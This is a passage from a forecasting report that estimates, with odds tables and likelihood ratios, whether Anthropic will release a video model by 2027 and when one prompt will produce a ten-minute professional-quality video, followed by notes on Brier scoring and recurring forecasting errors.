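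Growing computing supply is evidence in the other direction. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes a commitment of up to $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI's capacity, running into 2029. The newsletter thezvi puts all of Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and relays a claim that the company cannot cancel most of its cloud contracts. If demand for coding fell short of expectations, Anthropic would therefore have spare chips for video. But the newsletter also predicts that Anthropic will need more computing, so the ratio is only 1.3.

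| Step | Basis | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Anthropic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | Calculated | 23% | 13% |
| Starting odds | Calculated | 0.301 | 0.146 |
| Stated policy | Judgement | × 0.3 | × 0.7 |
| Rented alternatives | Judgement | × 0.8 | × 0.8 |
| Growing computing supply | Judgement | × 1.3 | × 1.3 |
| Final odds | Calculated | 0.094 | 0.106 |
| Final probability | Calculated | 9% | 10% |

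The forecast is 9%. The columns agree closely, but this gives the forecast only limited support because the same judgement produced both sets of ratios. In the three-company column, halving the policy ratio gives 4% and doubling it gives 16%. The starting rate is even less certain, and using the ends of its 95% interval gives 1% and 33%.

The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) mentions another possible sign, that Anthropic intends to explore uses of Claude in robotics. It gets a ratio of 1 because Anthropic could train a world model for robots and never sell it, or could use Claude to control robots without any video model.

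Converting the forecast into a date is one way to check it. A 9% chance over 1.07 years is a rate of 0.088 a year. At that rate, the chance of Anthropic's entry would reach 50% in late 2034, which seems too late for an industry in which companies change course within months. The rate probably rises after 2027, once Anthropic has had time to start and finish a video programme, so the 9% shouldn't be extended to later years at a constant rate.

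These events should move the forecast. Each row starts from 9%, and the ratios are judgements.

| Event | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic agrees to buy a company that sells its own video model | 60 | 86% |
| Reliable reports say customers are testing an Anthropic video model | 30 | 75% |
| Anthropic releases its own image model | 5 | 33% |
| Anthropic licenses a large library of footage, or advertises several jobs in video generation | 4 | 28% |
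| A later filing drops the sentence about video | 2 | 17% |
| Claude starts offering footage from a rented model | 0.8 | 7% |
| Anthropic gives notice that it is ending the SpaceXAI contract | 0.8 | 7% |
| No relevant news by July 1, 2027 | Passing time only | 4% |

A forecaster who sees both a footage licence and the job advertisements should apply the 4 only once, because both would come from the same decision to build a model.

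### When will one prompt produce a ten-minute video that rivals professional work?

The event is the release of a generally available product that returns a ten-minute video with sound from one prompt. Viewers who compare this video with a professional one made from the same brief, without knowing which is which, must choose the product's video at least 40% of the time. The product may join clips, but no person may help. The event's date is the day the product went on sale, even if the test comes later.

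The forecast depends heavily on the brief. CraftStory (2026) advertises videos of up to five minutes made from one picture of a person and a script, so a ten-minute lecture by a single presenter may soon be possible. But the 50 briefs in this question each require two speaking characters and three locations. The professional videos cost about $2,000 each, at the $200 a minute quoted earlier for business video.

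A 40% share of votes corresponds to a rating 70 points below the professionals'. If 95% of the professional videos are good enough, the simple voting rule used for ratings implies that 75% of the generated ones are too.

A developer could get there in three ways.

**Longer clips.** A ten-minute clip is 40 times as long as a 15-second one, or 5.3 doublings. If the maximum length of a clip made in a single pass doubled twice a year, it would reach ten minutes in mid-2029. At one doubling a year it would get there in spring 2032, and at the 0.58 a year between Veo 2 and Omni 1.2, in early 2036. Sellers' limits currently cluster at 15 seconds, which is the maximum for Google's latest model, for Suno's and, according to Cloudflare's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Preview*, for xAI's. CraftStory allows five minutes, which suggests that clips can be much longer when the subject is narrow, but its limit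 falls to 80 seconds when the camera moves.

**Assembly by an agent.** When an agent assembles the video from short clips, the obstacle is faulty shots rather than length. At four seconds a shot, ten minutes needs 150 shots. If viewers forgive three bad ones (judgement), at most 2% of the shots the agent accepts can be bad. When half of all clips are usable, the agent can let through at most 2% of the bad clips. When 80% are usable, it can let through 8%, so better video models also make checking easier. The shots must also form a coherent story, and Fan and colleagues still list fully end-to-end production among the open problems.

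**Many cheap attempts.** A product could generate the whole video many times and return the best version. One ten-minute take costs $42 at Google's price, and about $50 at Suno's price of $15 for three minutes. A budget of $200 buys four or five takes now, about 11 at the $0.03 a second forecast for the end of 2027, and about 50 two years after that if prices keep falling at the same rate. If one take in 20 is good enough, the chance of getting at least one rises from 23% with five takes to 92% with 50. The software still has to recognize a good take, and automatic judges remain unreliable.

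Generating video must also be affordable, and for businesses it already is. The filmmaker whose agents adapted a novel in July generated about 7.5 clips for each one used. At that ratio, ten minutes of finished video costs about $315 to generate, far less than the professional video.

A product needs both good pictures and an acceptable price, so the later of the two sets the date. Only one of the three routes has to succeed, so what matters there is which succeeds first. Averaging the routes' median dates would give roughly 2031, but that would be a mistake, because a working agent doesn't have to wait for longer clips.

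If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one had succeeded by a given date would be

P = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)

where *a*, *b* and *c* are the chances for each route. At the other extreme, if the same advances drove all three, the slower routes would never succeed without the fastest, and P would simply be the largest of the three. The truth is somewhere between, because every route benefits from better video models. The forecast takes the midpoint (judgement). The chances for the separate routes are also judgements, guided by the calculations above.

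| By | Longer clips | Agent assembly | Many attempts | Fully linked | Independent | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2027 | 1% | 8% | 2% | 8% | 11% | 9% |
| End of 2027 | 3% | 22% | 6% | 22% | 29% | 25% |
| End of 2028 | 8% | 48% | 18% | 48% | 61% | 54% |
| End of 2029 | 18% | 66% | 32% | 66% | 81% | 74% |
| End of 2030 | 28% | 77% | 44% | 77% | 91% | 84% |
| End of 2031 | 37% | 83% | 53% | 83% | 95% | 89% |
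| End of 2032 | 45% | 87% | 60% | 87% | 97% | 92% |

Reading between the rows gives a 10th percentile of July 2027, a median of November 2028 and a 90th percentile of April 2032.

The forecast for a 120-minute studio-quality film provides a check on this one. The film is 12 times as long and has to meet a much higher standard, so it must be less likely by any given date. The estimated chances by January 2028 are in the right order, at about 10% for the film and 25% here, though the gap could reasonably be wider.

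| Event | Change in the median date |
|---|---|
| An independent test finds that a product on sale can make a coherent four-minute video with two characters from one prompt | 5 months earlier |
| Automatic judges agree with people as often as people agree with each other | 6 months earlier |
| A leading seller offers 60-second clips with sound | 2 months earlier |
| The price of a leading model falls below $0.02 a second by mid-2027 | 1 month earlier |
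| Google stops selling video generation | 4 months later |
| No product has passed the ten-minute test by the end of 2027 | 7 months later |

The last row is calculated from the forecast. Removing the 25% probability assigned to dates before 2028 and rescaling the rest moves the median to June 2029, even without bad news. The other rows are judgements. Google's exit would matter less here than a single company's exit usually does, because any seller can meet the question's conditions.

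### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The 9% forecast for Anthropic will score about 0.008 if the event doesn't happen and about 0.83 if it does.

The score rewards honesty. If the true chance is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the average score is

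*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The forecaster can change only the last term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster who believes the probability is 9% but reports 0% to look decisive will get a worse score on average.

One result is very weak evidence of who forecasts better. Suppose the true chance is 9%, and a rival gives the unadjusted 23%. The rival's score will be worse by only 0.02 on average, while the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.08 on each question. It would take about 67 such independent questions for the average gap to reach twice its standard error. A forecaster therefore needs to record many dated forecasts and score them all, including the ones that look embarrassing.

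To score a distribution of dates, a forecaster first turns it into a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Has it happened by the end of 2027?", then scores each with the Brier rule and adds up the scores. With very closely spaced deadlines, this becomes the continuous ranked probability score.

Suppose the ten-minute product arrives in mid-2029. For the six year-end deadlines in the table, the forecast scores 0.06, 0.30, 0.07, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, for a total of 0.48. A forecaster nearly certain of 2028, who gave 5% by the end of 2027, 95% by the end of 2028 and 100% for each later deadline, would score 0.91. A vague forecast that started at 10% and rose ten points a year would score 1.31. The method penalizes both false precision and excessive caution, and it works even if the event has not happened by the last deadline.

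### Errors that recur

Each of these errors leaves a visible symptom, and each would have changed one of the forecasts above.

- **Counting only successes.** The symptom is a reference class in which every case ended in the event. Dropping Anthropic from the three-company class raises its starting probability from 23% to 40%, and the final answer from 9% to 17%.
- **Double-counting linked signs.** The symptom is two rows of evidence with the same explanation. Giving Amodei's interview its own ratio of 0.3, on top of the filing's, would have cut the 9% to 3%.
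- **Treating a demonstration as a product.** The symptom is a specification taken from an announcement, with nothing about access, price or the number of attempts. CraftStory announced its moving-camera feature while it was still in beta. A forecaster who used the company's advertised five minutes as the starting length for every kind of scene would need only one more doubling, which at one a year puts ten-minute clips at the end of 2027 instead of in 2032.
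- **Ignoring exit.** The symptom is the same probability for "released by" a date and "on sale on" that date. At the exit rate of 0.29 a year calculated earlier, a product has a 56% chance of surviving two years. The 9% chance that Anthropic releases a video model by the end of 2027 therefore becomes a 5% chance that it does so and is still selling video at the end of 2029.
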